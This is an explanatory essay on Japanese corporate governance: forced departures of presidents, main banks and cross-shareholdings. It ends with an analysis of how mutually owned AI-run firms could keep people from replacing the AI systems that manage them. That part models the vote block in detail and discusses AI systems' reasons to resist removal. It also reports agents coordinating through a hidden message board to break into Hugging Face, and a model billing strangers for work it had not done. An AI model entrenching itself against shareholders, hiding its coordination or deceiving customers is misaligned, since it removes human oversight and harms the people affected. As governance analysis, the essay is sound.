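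Researchers usually infer whether a president was forced out from what he did next. The common rule for Japan counts a departure as forced if the president did not become chairman. This rule can be wrong in both directions. Honda's retiring presidents, for example, do not customarily become chairman, so their ordinary retirements look like dismissals. Another company might remove a failing president by making him chairman early, which would look like a retirement. If such mistakes are random, they make presidents look less likely to be dismissed for bad results than they were.

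### Japanese and American executives in the 1980s

The best-known comparison, Kaplan's *Top Executive Rewards and Firm Performance* (1994), studied the largest companies in Japan and the United States and found that the link between results and executives' fortunes was broadly similar in the two countries. Kaplan and Ramseyer's *Those Japanese Firms with Their Disdain for Shareholders* (1996) gives the details for 119 Japanese industrial companies from 1980 to 1988. Four fifths of them belonged to a keiretsu.

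The table shows the estimated chance that an executive left in a given year. Representative directors are the few top executives, usually including the president, with legal authority to act for the company. Their figures include routine departures.

| Departure | Normal results | Share return 50 points below the market | Company made a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President, forced | 3.5 percent | 8.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
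| Representative directors, all departures | 14.3 percent | 18.9 percent | 25.3 percent |

These figures show that managers were not completely insulated. Slow sales growth did not make a forced departure more likely, which contradicts the popular belief that Japanese presidents had to worry only about market share. But most presidents were not forced out even after very poor results. If the 12.5 percent risk stayed the same each year, a president whose company lost money three years in a row would have had a two in three chance of avoiding dismissal.

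Kaplan and Ramseyer conclude that Japanese managers had good reason to maximise the share price. They note that poor share returns raised the turnover of top executives by about as much in Japan as in the United States, where it rose from 12.4 to 17.4 percent a year. They describe the effect in the two countries as roughly the same "impact (or lack of impact)", a fair caveat, because two equally weak systems would also produce similar results.

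Kaplan also excluded executives who lost their posts in takeovers, the kind of dismissal that cross-shareholdings were most likely to prevent. Over the nine years, 21.9 percent of the American companies were taken over or merged, compared with 2.5 percent of the Japanese ones. The similar figures therefore suggest that, outside takeovers, Japanese boards, banks and large shareholders together dismissed executives about as readily as their American counterparts did, but the overall risk to managers may still have differed.

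It is also unclear whether presidents lost their posts because the share price fell. When Kaplan put share returns, sales growth, changes in income and losses into one regression, only losses clearly predicted the forced departure of presidents. Companies that lose money usually have falling share prices too, so the share price may have mattered mainly as a sign of the losses. For representative directors, the clear predictors were instead share returns and sales growth. Kaplan found some evidence that Japanese executives were more exposed than American executives to low company income and less exposed to poor share returns. One would expect this pattern if lenders did much of the disciplining.

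Kang and Shivdasani (1995), in *Firm Performance, Corporate Governance, and Top Executive Turnover in Japan*, tested the role of lenders more directly with data from 1985 to 1990. Forced departures of presidents were rare, occurring at 3.1 percent of companies a year. They were more likely when a company's return on assets was low for its industry, its shares did badly or it made an operating loss. An industry-wide slump had no such effect, so companies apparently did not blame presidents for conditions their competitors also faced. Low earnings raised the risk of dismissal more at companies with ties to a main bank than at others.

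### Directors sent by banks and other companies

A bank or large shareholder worried about a company could place one of its own people on the board. Kaplan and Minton (1993), in *'Outside' Intervention in Japanese Companies*, examined when this happened and what followed. They counted directors who had previously worked for a bank or another, non-financial company.

In a normal year, a company had a 12.9 percent chance of appointing a director from a bank or another company. According to Kaplan and Ramseyer, the chance rose to 22.8 percent if its share return was 50 percentage points lower and to 26.1 percent if it made a loss. Losses made companies more likely to appoint bankers but had no clear effect on appointments from other companies. Companies were also more likely to appoint bankers when they had borrowed heavily, especially from a single lender. They were more likely to appoint directors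 from other companies when a few shareholders held large stakes or when they belonged to a keiretsu. Both kinds of director came from organisations with a lot of money at risk.

A new outside director had only one vote on a board of about 20, but the chance that the president left without becoming chairman was 11.1 percent in years when an outsider joined and 3.9 percent in other years. The difference remained after Kaplan and Minton allowed for the company's results. They concluded that appointments of bankers and of directors from other companies were both disciplinary. Bankers tended to join companies that were in financial distress or shrinking, while directors from other companies tended to join those with temporary problems.

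This is the best evidence that friendly shareholders sometimes turned against a president. A bank that had voted for him at every annual meeting could still send someone to replace him. But years in which an outsider joined the board were uncommon, so the figures imply that only about 30 percent of forced departures happened in such a year. In the other 70 percent, a bank may have applied pressure without sending anyone, or the president's colleagues or predecessor may have told him to go.

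Removing the president also left most of the management in place. Abe, in *Managerial Incentive Mechanisms and Turnover of Company Presidents and Directors in Japan*, found that directors lost their jobs over poor results, but that a president's abnormal departure did not cause other directors to resign. A hostile bidder would probably have replaced more of the board. Bank intervention was therefore a serious threat to a president but a smaller one to the career employees around him.

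### Aoki's account of the main bank

In Masahiko Aoki's theory, control of a company depends on its financial condition. While the company is healthy, its managers run it and promote their own successors, and neither the main bank nor the shareholders interfere. If its finances deteriorate past a certain point, control passes to the main bank, which decides whether to rescue or close the company and can replace its president.

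Suppose a company earns 10 billion yen a year before interest and owes its bank 3 billion in interest. If earnings fall to 5 billion, what is left for shareholders falls from 7 billion to 2 billion, but the bank still receives all its interest and does not intervene. If earnings fall to 2 billion, the company cannot pay the interest in full and the bank takes over. The managers know this, so they have a reason to work hard even in good years. Employees can also invest in skills useful only at that company, since no raider can buy it and break it up while it is doing reasonably well.

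In this theory, friendly shareholders keep outsiders from interfering while the company is healthy, and the bank provides the discipline that outsiders would otherwise have provided. Managers would therefore be insulated from shareholders over a wide range of results. For example, a president whose company earned 5 billion yen when it could have earned 10 billion would keep his post.

Kaplan's results for presidents fit this account fairly well, because losses were the clearest predictor of a forced departure. So does the finding that main-bank ties made dismissals more sensitive to earnings. The results for representative directors fit less well, since poor share returns predicted their departures even after Kaplan controlled for losses. The theory also leaves open whether the bank acts for anyone but itself. A bank in control of a struggling company may choose the plan most likely to get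 its loan repaid, even if another would be better for shareholders.

### Whose interests the banks protected

Morck and Nakamura, in *Banks and Corporate Control in Japan* (1999), studied 383 large manufacturers from 1981 to 1987. A little under half belonged to one of the six bank groups. Bankers joined a board in 171 of the 2,371 company-years. In 92 cases at least two bankers arrived together, and in five a banker became chief executive at once or soon afterwards.

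The table shows the estimated chance that a banker joins the board in a given year. "Poor results" means results in the worst tenth of companies relative to their industries. Liquidity here means cash flow compared with interest payments.

| Company | Normal results | Poor share return | Poor cash flow and liquidity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In a bank group | 6.4 percent | 8.8 percent | 18 percent |
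| Outside the groups | 3.9 percent | No significant effect | 7.6 percent |

Bankers were brought into companies outside the bank groups when those companies had trouble paying interest, but not when shareholders lost money. Inside the groups, poor share returns had some effect, but cash shortages had a much larger one.

Bankers also responded more to industry-wide slumps than to a company falling behind its competitors. For the whole sample, a very poor share return relative to the industry raised the chance of an appointment from 6.3 to only 6.8 percent, whereas a very poor return for the industry as a whole raised it to 8.4 percent. Kang and Shivdasani, by contrast, found that presidents did not lose their jobs because of industry slumps. A lender is concerned with being repaid, whoever is to blame, so it may send a banker to a company whose president has done nothing wrong.

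At companies outside the groups, the number of employees grew more slowly than at competitors in the year of the appointment and each of the next three years, by about 14 percentage points in total. Employment at companies in the groups kept pace with their industries, but their cash flow remained below the industry average in most of the following years. Cash flow at the other companies returned to about average. Some of that recovery may only reflect slower growth in these companies' assets, because cash flow was measured relative to assets.

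Morck and Nakamura conclude that banks made companies outside the keiretsu groups cut back to protect the banks' own loans, and that the evidence from inside the groups is consistent with banks propping up weak members. A company may avoid job cuts because it will need its workers when business recovers, so avoiding them does not prove bad management. But if bankers had come to improve these companies for shareholders, the companies' cash flow would probably have recovered more than it did.

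Morck and Nakamura also disagree with Aoki about why main banks charged their clients more than the market rate of interest, as earlier research had found. Aoki described the extra interest as a fee that shareholders paid for the bank's monitoring. Morck and Nakamura suggest that it was an insurance premium, which the company paid in return for rescue if it got into trouble. Monitoring would give shareholders better managers, whereas insurance would give managers a safer company, and possibly a safer job, at the shareholders' expense.

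The high interest rate alone cannot settle this, and a bank could provide both services. An insurer also has reason to monitor whoever it insures, and may demand a new president before it pays for a rescue, so frequent dismissals after a bank intervened fit either view. *Bank Monitoring, Firm Performance, and Top Management Turnover in Japan* (2003) re-examined the data on dismissals and supported Morck and Nakamura's view, finding that turnover depended on whether a company could meet its short-term obligations.

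Shareholders seem to have benefited when a president was forced out. Kang and Shivdasani (1996), in *Does the Japanese Governance System Enhance Shareholder Wealth?*, studied top management changes at 432 companies from 1985 to 1990. Share prices rose when the changes were announced, and they rose more when the departure was forced. This is a good reason to think bank intervention can have some value for shareholders, because replacing a bad president can help both lenders and owners.

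The price rise also suggests that the discipline was slow or unreliable. If investors had been confident that a failing president would soon be removed, the share price would already have reflected the expected benefit of his departure, and the announcement would have made little difference.

### Whether outside directors made a difference

Miwa and Ramseyer (2002), in *Who Appoints Them, What Do they Do?*, examined which of about 1,000 large listed companies had outside directors between 1986 and 1994, and whether those companies performed better. They reasoned that if boards did not matter, outside directors would be distributed randomly across companies. If boards mattered and many companies had too few outsiders, companies with more of them should perform better. If competition had already led each company to the board that suited it, appointments would follow a pattern but have no visible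 link to performance.

Bankers tended to sit on the boards of companies that were smaller, had heavy debts or had little property to mortgage. Retired officials tended to join the boards of construction companies that built public works. Executives from other businesses tended to join construction companies that worked for private clients, or companies in which their own employer had a large stake. Companies with more outside directors did not perform reliably better or worse, either in the boom of the late 1980s or in the slump that followed.

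Miwa and Ramseyer infer that competition had pushed companies towards suitable boards. Another possible explanation is that many of these directors were appointed for reasons other than raising shareholder returns. A banker on the board of a company with nothing to mortgage could monitor an unsecured loan, and a retired official could help a builder win government contracts. Appointments made for these purposes would also follow a pattern, but need not improve performance enough for a regression to detect.

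Abe and Jung (2004), in *Cross-Shareholdings, Outside Directors, and Managerial Turnover*, followed 6,660 directors of 192 electrical machinery companies from 1990 to 1999 and grouped the outside directors by where they had worked before. About a third of the directors had come from outside, but 61 percent of those had worked for a company that held shares in the one they joined. They called directors who had not previously worked for a bank or shareholder "pure" outsiders.

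Pure outsiders on the board made inside directors more likely to lose their seats when the company did badly, but only where ownership was concentrated. Directors who had worked for banks, cross-shareholders or other corporate shareholders had no such effect. This is some of the most direct evidence on friendly shareholders, because it concerns people who came from them. It suggests that these directors usually did not supervise managers on behalf of all shareholders.

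This finding doesn't necessarily contradict Kaplan and Minton's, because the two studies measured different things. Kaplan and Minton looked at the year in which an outsider joined the board, when a bank or shareholder may have just decided to intervene. Abe and Jung looked at everyone on the board, including people who had joined years earlier to maintain a business relationship. A former banker could have helped remove a president on arrival and then supported the new one for years afterward. The studies also covered different decades, and Abe and Jung's results come from a single industry.

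### From 1990 to 2013

Miyajima, Ogawa and Saito (2017), in *Changes in Corporate Governance and Top Executive Turnover*, studied executive turnover during the years when banks sold many of their shares. Their sample is 500 companies chosen at random from the main section of the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The average stake of a company's main bank fell from 4.0 percent in 1998 to 2.4 percent in 2005, while foreign institutions' average holding rose from 5.8 to 14.0 percent.

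They defined a forced departure more strictly than Kaplan did. A president who was still on the board a year later, even as an ordinary director, did not count. They compared three measures of performance: return on assets (profit before interest divided by everything the company owns), return on equity (the profit left for shareholders divided by the shareholders' capital), and the return on the shares.

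The difference between return on assets and return on equity matters because banks and shareholders can fare very differently in the same year. Suppose a company has assets of 100 billion yen, of which lenders financed 60 billion at 5 percent interest and shareholders 40 billion. If it earns 4 billion before interest, the lenders receive 3 billion and 1 billion is left for shareholders. Ignoring tax, the return on assets is 4 percent and the return on equity 2.5 percent. If earnings fall to 3 billion, the return on assets is 3 percent and the lenders are still paid in full, but the return on equity is zero.

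The table shows the increase, in percentage points, in the yearly risk of a forced departure when performance fell by one standard deviation, a measure of how much results typically vary between companies. For return on assets, one standard deviation was about 4 percentage points.

| | 1990–1997 | 1998–2005 | 2006–2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forced departures, as a percentage of all departures | 18.6 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
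| Added risk from a lower return on assets | About 2 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Added risk from a lower return on equity | 0.73 | 1.48 | 1.95 |

The risk of dismissal from a low return on assets hardly changed as the main banks withdrew, so presidents did not become safer. Results that mattered to shareholders became more important, and the effect of a poor share return grew from 0.71 points in the first period to 1.32 in the last.

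The shift towards shareholders looks real, because return on equity became a better predictor than its closer correlation with return on assets can explain. That correlation rose from 0.39 in the first two periods to 0.56 in the last. If companies had responded only to return on assets, a low return on equity should have added roughly 0.8 points (0.39 times 2) in the first two periods and 1.1 in the last. Miyajima and colleagues found a figure close to this for 1990 to 1997, but their later figures are much higher than these estimates.

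Forced departures also roughly doubled, from about 2.5 percent of presidents a year in the first period to about 5 percent in the last. Most of the increase remained after Miyajima and colleagues controlled for performance and time in office. Companies had apparently become more willing to dismiss presidents regardless of results, or less inclined to keep former presidents on the board.

Foreign institutions seem to have contributed to the new emphasis on return on equity. When return on equity fell by one standard deviation, the risk of a forced departure rose by about 0.7 points more at a company where foreign institutions held 20 percent of the shares than at one where they held none. Foreign ownership had no significant effect of this kind before 1998. A foreign institution with a stake of more than 3 percent also made dismissals more sensitive to performance, but a Japanese institution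 with a stake that large did not. Miyajima and colleagues suggest that Japanese institutions may have been held back by business ties to the companies, which also gave banks and insurers a reason to support managers.

Main banks still had some influence between 2006 and 2013. A low return on assets raised a president's risk of dismissal more at companies with strong ties to a main bank, though the number of such companies had halved since 1990. Having at least three independent directors on a board made dismissals more sensitive to return on assets, but having only one or two made them less sensitive. This suggests that some companies appointed a few outsiders to look well governed. The data end two years before the Corporate Governance Code took effect and many more companies appointed independent directors, so these results may not describe boards today.

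The study also found strong insulation at companies run by a founding family with at least 5 percent of the shares. The top executive's yearly chance of leaving was 8.5 percentage points lower there than at other companies, and the link between a low return on assets and departure was about three quarters weaker. Presidents of the other companies in the sample clearly had less protection, even in the 1990s.

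Where another company owned 30 percent or more of the shares, the president was 7 percentage points more likely to leave in a given year and 3 points more likely to be forced out. His departure was not significantly more sensitive to the company's results. Miyajima and colleagues think the parent companies moved presidents around as part of their personnel policy. This fits the case of Toyota's suppliers, whose presidents answered to Toyota.

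### Keeping a post by avoiding difficult decisions

A president can also reduce his risk of dismissal by avoiding decisions that might go wrong. Suppose an investment has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 billion yen and a 40 percent chance of losing 8 billion, for an average gain of 2.8 billion. If the investment failed and pushed the company into a loss, Kaplan's estimates imply that the president's risk of a forced departure that year would rise from 3.5 to 12.5 percent. Success would lower his risk only slightly, because it is already fairly low.

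Pay did little to offset this. Kaplan and Ramseyer report that a share return 50 percentage points higher raised directors' pay by about 9 percent over the next two years, while a loss reduced it by 13 percent. Managers who lose control only in a crisis have a strong reason to avoid crises but a weaker one to improve a mediocre company, so Aoki's system could encourage caution even if the bank did its job perfectly.

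Ikeda, Inoue and Watanabe (2018), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life*, treated larger cross-shareholdings and other stable holdings as a sign that managers were better protected from the stock market. Better-protected managers were less likely to make large investments or restructure their businesses. Managers whom institutional investors and independent directors monitored closely were more willing to do both.

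These findings count against the idea in Osano's 1996 model that protection from takeovers would free managers to invest for the long term. They do not refute the model, since a protected manager might make fewer large investments but choose better ones. They also suggest that dismissals alone are an incomplete measure of insulation. A president who closes no factories and enters no new markets may never make the kind of loss that leads the bank to intervene, and so may retire on schedule and be counted as a routine departure.

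### Cause and effect

None of these studies assigned friendly shareholders, banks or outside directors to companies at random, so companies with large friendly shareholdings may differ from others in ways that also affect how they invest and whom they dismiss.

Weak companies had more reason to look for friendly shareholders, and banks kept more of their shares in clients that depended on them for loans. An old manufacturer in a declining industry might have many friendly shareholders and make few large investments. Its managers may be avoiding difficult decisions, or it may have nothing worth investing in. If the decline came first, breaking up their block of shares would not make the company invest more.

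Debt might similarly explain the apparent effect of a main bank. Suppose two companies each earn 5 billion yen before interest, but one owes 1 billion in interest and the other owes 4 billion. If earnings fall by 2 billion at both, the first can still pay easily and the second cannot pay in full. The second company's president would be at risk of dismissal whether the lender was a main bank or a group of bondholders. Companies with strong main-bank ties usually borrowed more, so finding that their dismissals were more sensitive to earnings does not by itself show that the bank relationship was the cause.

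The timing of bank appointments is also hard to interpret, because a banker's arrival and a president's departure could both follow from bad news that insiders knew but the published accounts did not yet show. Kaplan and Minton controlled for measured performance but could not control for this private knowledge. Some of the presidents who left when a banker arrived would probably have left anyway.

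Banks also chose which companies to rescue. In the 1990s, banks with little capital commonly kept lending to hopeless borrowers because writing off the loans would have reduced that capital further. A borrower's president could then keep his post because the bank was weak, without any protection from friendly shareholders. But a bank might also support a company because it expected a recovery, in which case the president would keep his post on merit.

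Foreign investors preferred large companies with easily traded shares and substantial sales abroad, and these companies may have adopted stricter standards for their presidents before the foreigners arrived. Miyajima and colleagues measured foreign ownership at the start of each year, so their result cannot come from foreigners buying shares after a dismissal. It could still come from lasting differences between the companies foreigners preferred and those they avoided.

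Researchers could partly avoid these problems by using the banks' forced share sales in the late 1990s to compare how readily the same company dismissed its president before and after its bank sold. The comparison could still be biased, because the banks chose which shares to sell.

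## What the Japanese case implies for AI-run firms that own one another

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems make the main management decisions, whoever its legal directors are. If several such firms held shares in one another, the systems running them might become as hard to replace as Japanese company presidents once were. Such a group is hypothetical, since the AI-run businesses discussed below were single ventures that people owned and could close. The analogy with keiretsu helps identify what the group would need to protect its managers, but it cannot show that AI systems would behave like company presidents.

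### Investments among AI companies

Commentators already use the word keiretsu for the investments that link AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. Asia Times reports that many have applied it to the chip maker Nvidia's stakes in its suppliers. However, human executives run these companies, and the pattern of ownership differs from that of a Japanese group.

The best-known stakes run in one direction. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $840 billion, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s A.I. Bets Beyond GPUs* (2026). At that valuation the money bought about 3.6 percent of the company, a typical size for a keiretsu stake. DW reports that Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that Anthropic buys cloud services from both. The chip maker AMD gave OpenAI warrants to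 buy AMD shares at a nominal price. Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* adds that under a 2025 agreement OpenAI was to acquire $350 million of shares in the cloud company CoreWeave, in which Nvidia is also an investor. None of these companies owns shares in one of its own shareholders, either directly or through a chain of other companies, so these are not cross-shareholdings.

Investments among AI companies look more like the one-way stakes that Japanese banks and insurers bought to win business than like mutual shareholdings. Microsoft and Nvidia invested about $15 billion in Anthropic, which is to spend about $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and Nvidia's chips, according to Global Finance's *AI's Financial Circle Game*. Flash.gr calls its keiretsu comparison an analogy and notes that the AI industry has no single corporate structure of that kind.

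It is less clear how many votes the investors have. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, says that the large technology companies do not hold controlling stakes in OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon put much of its money into Anthropic through convertible notes. Like OpenAI's warrants, these normally carry no votes until the holder exchanges them for shares.

The AI companies also show little sign of keiretsu loyalty. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia says its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are likely its last* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the investments were probably its last because both companies planned to list on the stock market. Two months after Nvidia committed about $10 billion to Anthropic, Anthropic's chief executive publicly attacked American chip makers for selling to China. Critics of these deals mostly worry that the companies are inflating one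 another's sales and valuations. The IMF judged this financial risk modest in April 2026, and it has little to do with whether shareholders can replace managers.

### How far AI systems run businesses

Andon Market is a shop in San Francisco that an AI agent called Luna has managed since April 2026. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, orders goods, sets prices and plans shifts.

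After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had to pay Anthropic for the AI alone, and a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop averaged about $130 a day, though Luna had estimated early on that it needed about $500 a day to break even. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) suggests that pricing was part of the problem, since Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

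Andon Labs remained in charge. It legally employs the shop's staff and handles personnel matters, according to bzh.life, a Ukrainian site summarising a Bloomberg report. Andon Labs also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

An AI-run café in Stockholm has similar difficulties. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI costs at least as much as the café earns.

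For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and spent about $2,800 on computing and $360 on purchases. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and another put itself to sleep for over 40 hours. In an earlier test, described in *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave one model an existing phone app to run for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no new revenue.

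These tests were hard because few people could build a profitable business in three days with $300. AI systems do better when people direct them. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes a biotech start-up whose agent is managing construction of a laboratory on a budget of about $500,000. It also quotes an investor who met a founder with no employees and a drug in animal testing. In both cases, a human founder chose the business and set the agents to work.

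AI systems can therefore do much of the work of some small companies, but these trials give little reason to think they can yet run one profitably on their own. Until they can, mutual shareholdings would not protect AI-run firms for long, because a firm that runs out of money closes no matter how its shareholders vote.

### Human directors and automated companies

Company law generally puts people in charge, at least formally. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many large American companies, requires every director to be a natural person. Argentina's government proposed looser rules at the end of May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill to create the "automated company", which would operate through algorithms or AI agents and need no employees for its ordinary operations. elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* describes such companies as having no human managers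 either. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* cites corporate lawyers' view that a human administrator would have to oversee operations, and reports that no company had yet tied its plans to the bill. Ámbito's *Javier Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin trabajadores* describes the bill as still in committee, with critics warning of "artificial impunity".

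AI systems could still make a firm's decisions even if its directors were human. Most directors of large Japanese companies owed their seats to the president they were supposed to supervise. In a group of AI-run firms that own one another, the other firms' votes would help elect each human director, so he would owe his seat partly to AI systems. He could keep it by approving whatever his own firm's system proposed.

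*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Argentine bill would also require a human promoter with unlimited liability. Because the promoter could lose his own savings, he would have a strong reason to prevent debts and damage claims. Like a Japanese main bank, he would have less reason to care whether shareholders earn 3 percent or 10. Another clause would weaken shareholders directly by making indefinite terms the default for directors of Argentine companies. Shareholders unhappy with a director would then have to organise a vote to remove him instead of waiting for his term to end.

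### Companies without human controllers

Some legal scholars have asked whether a company could operate without human control. Bayern (2017), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, argues that existing law already allows software to act through a limited liability company, a flexible American form of business. Software is not a legal person, but the company is, and its founding agreement can bind it to do whatever a program determines. The program could then, in effect, own property and make contracts. Bayern, Burri and colleagues examine versions of this arrangement under German and Swiss law in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*.

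*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) treats the same possibility as a danger. LoPucki expects companies with no human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. A corporate identity would also help them hide that software controls them. In a newspaper article, he claimed that legal scholars agree that anyone may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company.

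Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) replies that ordinary corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments seldom punish the people nominally in charge of them. The keiretsu partly support this reply, since Japanese presidents escaped most of their shareholders' influence without any software. Firms that own one another would also differ from those LoPucki describes because they would still have human shareholders, who would be publicly known and entitled to the profits but would have too few votes to change the management.

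*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower loss of control. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A company that needs workers, for example, has to offer them acceptable pay, and its managers can refuse to carry out a decision they find repugnant. As institutions come to rely on AI systems instead, they face less pressure to serve people. The paper argues that people could lose control in this way without any AI system seeking power, and that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

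Japanese companies that were largely free of shareholder pressure still depended on employees, customers and banks. An AI-run firm with no employees would lack the restraint that employees provided, so its insulation from shareholders would matter more than it did for a Japanese company.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises an assumption it finds in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and in a similar one by Kasirzadeh, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. The assumption also matters for mutually owned firms, because even those without employees would need chips, electricity and customers, which people could withhold for as long as they controlled them.

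### Ten firms that each own 5 percent of the others

Suppose ten AI-run firms each own 5 percent of each of the others. Nine friendly shareholders then hold 45 percent of each firm, close to the 45.6 percent of the Japanese market that NLI estimates stable shareholders held in 1991. People own the remaining 55 percent. The firms could build these stakes without spending money, by exchanging newly issued shares. People would have owned all the shares before the exchange, so they could have prevented it unless they had already authorized the directors to issue more.

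If each firm has operating assets worth $100 million and no debt, its shares are worth about $182 million in total by the formula given earlier. People own 55 percent of each firm's shares, worth $100 million, so together they own the whole underlying value of the ten firms. To replace the AI system that manages one of the firms, they must elect directors willing to switch to another system, but the AI systems at the other nine firms decide how 45 percent of the votes are cast.

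The table shows the percentage of people's votes that a challenger must exceed to win a simple majority, depending on how many of the nine friendly firms change sides.

| Firms that vote with the challenger | If people vote all their shares | If people vote 80 percent of their shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.9 percent | Impossible |
| One | 81.8 percent | 89.8 percent |
| Two | 72.7 percent | 78.4 percent |
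| Three | 63.6 percent | 67.0 percent |
| Five | 45.5 percent | 44.3 percent |

People can therefore keep their entire economic claim on the firms and still be unable to replace the AI systems that manage them. That claim would also become less secure, because a firm could keep its profits and spend them on projects its shareholders dislike, and they could not force it to pay dividends. They could sell their shares, but buyers would pay less because they would have no more power over the firm.

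A rule that people must own AI-run firms might not prevent this. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The ten firms could not own one another if only people could hold A-corp shares, but if the law required only that the beneficial owners, who ultimately receive the profits, be people, the firms would comply even while owning one another. A rule meant to preserve human control would therefore have to cover votes as well as profits.

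Rules that count each shareholder separately would also miss the block. Japan's limit on voting reciprocal stakes starts at a quarter of the votes, far above the stakes in this example. The Japanese rule that forced Pickens to explain his financing applied only to holdings above 5 percent. No single stake here would trigger it, although the nine stakes in each company add up to 45 percent.

If copies of one AI model ran all ten firms, a court might treat the firms as one shareholder with 45 percent. It would first have to decide whether the copies were one agent or ten. *How to Count AIs*, in which Arbel and colleagues develop their proposal, treats this as a basic legal problem, because developers can copy AI systems instantly and the copies can then diverge.

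### Whether the firms would stay loyal

Japanese presidents protected one another partly to keep their jobs. An AI system has no such personal stake and may not care whether it is replaced, but it could have other reasons to stay. Arbel and colleagues point out that an agent in control of a company's assets needs them to pursue its goals. A system told to expand a business over ten years cannot do so if a new board removes it in the third year.

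If each firm's AI system had instructions to maintain good relations with trading partners, it might routinely vote for their managers, as Japanese insurers did. Some people would also gain from keeping a system in place. Its supplier, for example, would lose a customer if shareholders replaced it with a competitor's product.

A-corps could easily detect when a friendly shareholder sold its shares. Japanese groups relied on a securities firm to warn a company when such a shareholder wanted to sell. A-corps would have to record changes of ownership in a public register, which AI systems could check continuously. The register would also help people notice a block while it was still small.

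Repeated dealings could strengthen or weaken the block. AI-run firms that traded with one another every day could punish a seller at once. The AI systems managing them would not have to retire after four to eight years, as Japanese presidents typically did, so a promise could last longer. But a firm will give up money now for trade later only if it expects to survive. With interest at 8 percent and no risk of failure, losing a dollar a year forever costs a firm $12.50 today. If the firm has only an even chance of surviving each year, the same loss costs it about 86 cents. Judging by the 2026 trials, AI-run firms would do better to accept a bidder's premium.

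Copies of one model running different firms might coordinate more easily than twenty company presidents. A keiretsu company had reason to sell its shares in the group early if its managers suspected that other members were about to sell theirs. A copy could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do in their position, so it would have less reason to suspect them.

The same similarity could make the block vulnerable to a high bid. A premium that persuaded three Japanese companies to sell might not persuade the other seventeen, because their finances and presidents differed. Nine copies in similar positions would tend to accept or refuse together, so a bidder who offered enough could obtain the whole 45 percent at once. Differences in the firms' instructions and finances would reduce this risk, but they would also make it harder for the copies to predict one another.

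If the firms used the model as a service, its developer could alter or withdraw it at all ten, which would give the developer power over them much like Toyota's over its suppliers. Outside shareholders would be no better off unless the developer took their side. The developer would not have this power over a firm that ran its own copy of the model on its own computers.

There is some evidence that AI agents cooperate without being told to. In October 2026, investors in New York put 14 agents in a closed chat room for half an hour. The agents began looking for ways to work together, and one invited the others onto its podcast. NTV's *Yöneticileri masada yemek yiyordu. Yapay zeka ajanları kendi aralarında ne konuştu?* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, also describes a more serious case from July. Many agents built on OpenAI's technology set up a hidden message board and cooperated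 in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face, telling one another when to wait and when to proceed.

The July case is strong evidence that agents can coordinate an attack that takes days and serves a common task, but much weaker evidence that separate firms would turn down money for years to protect one another's managers. None of the agents had to give up a takeover premium, and none owned shares in another's company.

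### Which checks would still work

Creditors removed the presidents of Japanese companies more often than shareholders did. An AI-run firm with little debt would have no main bank, but it would have to buy computing power, and the supplier could stop the firm within hours by cutting off service. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic already has some features of main banking, although people run both companies. According to Flash.gr, Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, provides much of its computing power and has arranged up to $20 billion of financing for it, partly dependent on milestones in building computing capacity.

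A computing supplier would probably intervene for the same reasons as a main bank. It wants its bills paid, so it might tolerate a mediocre firm for years and act only when payments stopped. Software could automatically cut off a firm that missed a payment, but deciding whether to rescue the firm and which system should run it next requires judgment. If an AI-run member of the group made those decisions, creditor pressure would give people no additional control.

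Regulation depends more clearly on human decisions. Japanese banks sold many of their shares because they had to meet capital requirements, and courts stopped some managers from issuing shares to friendly shareholders. The officials and judges didn't need any votes at those companies. Arbel and colleagues would give the state similar power over A-corps by letting courts seize their registered assets. In the ten-firm example, a legislature could ban firms from voting shares in their own shareholders. People's 55 percent would then carry all the votes, and the firms could keep their stakes as investments. But legislators would have to pass that law, perhaps while the firms were profitable and breaking no existing rule.

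Disclosure can reveal a block of cross-held shares, but people, or the institutions that vote for them, still have to act to break it up. They need the information in time, and Japanese reports on strategic shareholdings often still come too late. AI could help small shareholders use these reports, because software can read hundreds of them in an afternoon and identify which firms own one another.

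Outside investors always held a substantial part of keiretsu companies' shares, but they gained influence over managers only after the cross-held blocks shrank and foreign institutions bought more shares, as at Aderans in 2008. In the ten-firm example, people hold 55 percent of the shares, but if no regulator required the firms to sell, they might wait much longer than investors in Japan did for the cross-held block to shrink.

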